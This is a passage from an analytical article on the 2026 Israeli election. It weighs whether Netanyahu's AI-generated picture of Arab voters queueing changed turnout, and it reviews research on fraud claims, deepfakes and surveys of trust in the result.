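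No published study appears to have isolated the effect of the 2015 warning. A researcher could compare how turnout changed after noon in places where Likud sent many texts and places where it sent few. Even that comparison would be unreliable, since Likud presumably sent most of its texts where it expected them to work.

### Did warnings keep Arab voters at home?

Arab turnout reached 63.5% in 2015, its highest level since the early 2000s, according to Rudnitzky's *Back to the Knesset?*. BuzzFeed News' *Netanyahu's Dire Warnings Of Arab Turnout Drive Rush To The Polls* describes one Palestinian citizen in Ramle who voted for the first time because a Likud text message made her so angry. She made sure that her two daughters and her sister voted too.

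In a similar case in September 2019, Netanyahu accused Arab parties of trying to steal the election, and Likud told a television channel that it had put facial recognition cameras outside Arab polling stations. Euronews (2019) reported that analysts had concluded the camera story was false and meant to intimidate. Arab turnout rose from 49% in April to 60% in September, and the Arab parties' combined vote rose from 337,000 to about 430,000. Al-Monitor (2019) described this as quite likely a response to the fraud accusations. Euronews reported that Netanyahu's conduct also seemed to have put off moderate right-wing voters.

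Unity among the Arab parties is a good alternative explanation, and could account for much of the rise without any effect from Netanyahu. The parties ran together in 2015 and in September 2019, but not in April 2019, when some Palestinian citizens were also calling for a boycott, as Brookings noted. Greater unity could also have raised Arab turnout in 2026, when the parties ran as two lists, down from three in 2022.

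A study with a comparison group gives better evidence that hostility can mobilise Arab voters. Israeli authorities had replaced elected mayors with appointed committees in many towns, a disproportionate number of them Arab. In *Biased Policy and Political Behavior*, Ben-Bassat and Dahan (2018) found that Arab voters in those towns became more likely to vote. But losing an elected mayor is a much bigger grievance than a post on X, and people have years to get angry about it.

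The Joint List was worried about complacency, a different mechanism from insult. The best-known experiments on this are also evidence against its fear. In *Descriptive Social Norms and Motivation to Vote* (2009), Gerber and Rogers reported on telephone campaigns in New Jersey and California in which callers told some people to expect high turnout and others to expect low turnout. Those told to expect high turnout were more motivated to vote. But the study measured intentions, not actual voting, and Americans who get a friendly phone call may react differently from Arab citizens who see a hostile post.

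Arab turnout in 2026 was estimated at about 70%, so there is no sign that large numbers of Arab voters stayed home. The picture could still have lowered turnout slightly, for example from 71% to 70%.

### Why the turnout figures can't settle it

Because the polls missed Likud's strength in 2026, people may look for an explanation late in the campaign. Roei Elman of ynet (2026) reported that exit polls had given Netanyahu's bloc between 50 and 60 seats. Shmuel Rosner, Channel 13's pollster, said he had not seen Likud's rise at any stage. Tzuriel Sharon of i24NEWS was amazed by Arab turnout.

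The polling miss has possible explanations other than a late surge. Tomer Shamai (2026), in Globes' *למה רוב הסוקרים פספסו את תוצאות הבחירות* ("Why most pollsters missed the election results"), points to biased samples and to pollsters who ignored a very large share of undecided voters on the right. He also reports that one pollster had identified the trend in advance. If the trend was visible before election day, a picture posted that day can't have started it.

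The turnout figures, like those from 2015, don't show what turnout would have been if Netanyahu hadn't shared the picture. Right-wing voters who saw it had usually seen his other warnings too, and many had heard from activists or relatives. The Arab parties were also working hard to get people to vote. A late rise in turnout in a Likud town could therefore have several causes.

Timing may also have limited the effect, since the earliest known report of the picture came after about 70% of voters had probably voted.

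Even so, a very small effect could have mattered. Likud said after the count that disqualifying 4,612 votes would move a seat from Ra'am to the right. According to Arutz Sheva's *הליכוד טען ש-4,612 קולות ישנו את תוצאות הבחירות* (2026), a data analyst put the number at 6,675, because Ra'am and the Joint List had agreed to pool their surplus votes. A few thousand more votes for a well-placed list on Netanyahu's side could presumably have moved the seat too.

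If the picture reached a million people and 4,000 of them voted because of it, turnout among them would rise by 0.4 percentage points. A randomised experiment would need about 170,000 people in each group to detect a difference that small reliably. An effect large enough to move a seat could therefore be far too small for any ordinary survey to find.

Sharon Haleva-Amir, a communications professor at Reichman University, told Kennedy that because AI's influence is opaque, "We will not be able to know." She is probably right about this election, but part of the obstacle is access to data. X can see which accounts were shown the post and when, and officials know who voted. Combining those records would raise serious privacy problems, and the people who saw the post still wouldn't be similar to those who didn't.

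### Experiments on fraud claims and on AI fakes

Experiments avoid this difficulty by randomly assigning what people see. In *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* (2021), Berlinski, Doyle, Guess and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 Americans after the 2018 midterm elections. Some read tweets alleging voter fraud without evidence, some read such tweets followed by fact-checks, and a control group read tweets on other subjects.

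The fraud claims lowered confidence in elections, mostly among Republicans and people who approved of Donald Trump, whose side was making the claims. They didn't lower support for democracy itself, and the fact-checks did not measurably restore confidence. The average effect was modest, but participants read only a handful of tweets, while some Israelis had heard claims of election theft for weeks. That repetition might add to the damage, or it might mean that most people had already made up their minds.

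If Israelis react similarly, the Central Elections Committee's denials will have done little to reassure Likud voters. The source of a correction seems to matter. In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (2025), Carey, Fogarty, Gehrke and colleagues found that two approaches raised confidence in elections in the United States and Brazil. One gave people information about election safeguards before false claims could reach them, and the other showed them statements from people speaking against their own side's interest.

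Israelis had a statement of that kind from David Zini, whom Netanyahu's government had appointed to head the Shin Bet. On election day he called the vote proper and its supervision inspiring, as Moran Azoulay of ynet recalled the next day when she reported Likud's accusation. A Likud voter had more reason to believe Zini than to believe FakeReporter. But within days he asked to investigate the leaders of Arab parties, which probably undid any reassurance he had given.

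Research on AI-generated fakes gives less reason for alarm than many people expected, though the best experiments use video. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Barari, Lucas and Munger tested invented political scandals on a representative sample of 5,750 Americans. Nearly half of those who watched a deepfake believed it, but the same scandal was about as convincing in text or audio. Simon and Altay reviewed the wider evidence in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) and argued that fears about generative AI in elections had exceeded its demonstrated effects.

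Labels may not remove the effects that do exist. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, found that a fake confession still influenced participants' judgement of the person in it after a warning that the video was fake. The Central Elections Committee similarly told Kennedy that fakes can leave a lasting impression even when labelled.

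None of these studies tested a fake picture of a crowd on election day. Netanyahu could have posted a genuine photograph of a queue instead of the Sakhnin picture, and viewers would have received the same warning. The use of AI therefore probably made very little difference, even if the warning itself brought out many voters.

Popularity figures also don't show whether the false items affected turnout or trust in the result. Researchers at the Open University found that almost 15% of more than 50,000 campaign posts contained AI-generated deepfakes, with Likud using them in just under a third of its posts. Ifigenia Moutzi, a disinformation researcher, found in a separate analysis for Kennedy that AI-generated posts received nearly three times as many likes as others. But likes mostly come from people who already agree, and one of the popular posts put Eisenkot in the video game *Grand Theft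 Auto*, which nobody would take for real.

### Trust before and after the vote

Many Israelis had doubts about the election before the fake queue pictures appeared. The Media Line's *Israeli Public Trust in Political Representation Hits 20-Year Low* reported an Israel Democracy Institute survey in which nearly half of respondents expected political actors inside Israel to try to sway the result improperly. By the beginning of September, the share was 59% (Israel Democracy Institute, 2026).

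Other pollsters asked whether the vote would be fair. i24NEWS's *Survey warns of declining trust in Israel's democracy ahead of elections* gives results from the Jewish People Policy Institute (JPPI), and Reichman University's *Electoral Integrity* (2026) covers January and April. Chalfant's *Israelis lose faith in elections ahead of vote* (2026) gives Gallup's figure from a week before the vote. In *Overwhelming Majority of Israelis Think There is Danger to the Integrity* (2026), the Israel Democracy Institute asked 600 Jewish and 151 Arab citizens about threats to the election's integrity. The Jerusalem Post (2026) published the answers by political camp.

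| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| JPPI, January | Will the election be free and fair? | 65% yes |
| Reichman University, January and April | Will the election be free and fair? | 62%, then 61% yes |
| Israel Democracy Institute, July–August | Is the election's integrity in danger? | Jews 72% yes, Arabs 58.5%; Right 66%, Center 76%, Left 90.5% |
| Gallup, October | Do you have faith in the vote's integrity? | 56% yes |

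The survey questions were worded too differently for the numbers to form a trend, but the answers differed by political camp. Before the vote, the right worried least about the election's integrity, and in the survey that The Media Line reported, it was also the most confident that the vote would be free and fair. In Reichman University's April survey, 48% of the public expected people linked to the government to try to skew the results, while 36% expected it of people linked to the opposition. Likud then told right-wing voters, who had trusted the system most, that their opponents had stolen the election.

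The left might have reacted badly to defeat too. In a JPPI survey from May, 81% of left-wing respondents called losing the election "intolerable", which Israel National News presented as a severe crisis of trust. But people can find defeat intolerable and still accept that officials counted the votes correctly.

Reported exposure to false material was similar across the political camps. The Jerusalem Post's *Quarter of Israelis consider using AI for election votes, survey shows* gives results by camp from the Israel Internet Association's survey of 1,005 people, published in August. On the right, 73.3% said they had encountered election disinformation frequently or occasionally, compared with 69.5% in the center and 68.9% on the left. These differences are small enough to be sampling error. About 57% of all respondents said they had encountered fake or impersonating accounts at least occasionally,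 and 48% said they had seen people use AI to harm or defame someone.

Most surveys after the vote asked whether people liked the result. JPPI found that 62% were dissatisfied (Israel National News, *JPPI Poll*, 2026), and the Israel Democracy Institute's November survey found 61% (The Jerusalem Post, *Most Israelis unhappy with election results but hopeful about democratic future*). Among Jewish respondents, 47% of the left and 18% of the right were satisfied. Neither bloc had won a majority, so people had good reason to be unhappy even with a result they fully believed.

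The same November survey found that 51% of Israelis were optimistic about the future of democratic rule, up from 36% in August. The right, at 52%, was about as optimistic as the center, so Likud's voters don't seem to have lost faith in large numbers. But most of the improvement came before the vote, as optimism had already reached 45.5% in September.

The most direct evidence comes from a study by Nimrod Nir of the Agam Institute, which Anna Barsky of Maariv reported on 30 November. In it, 67.3% of the public rejected the claim that the election had been "stolen". The remaining third may include people who weren't sure. Netanyahu's bloc won about 44% of the seats, so even if everyone in that third had voted for it, roughly a quarter of the bloc's voters rejected Likud's claim.
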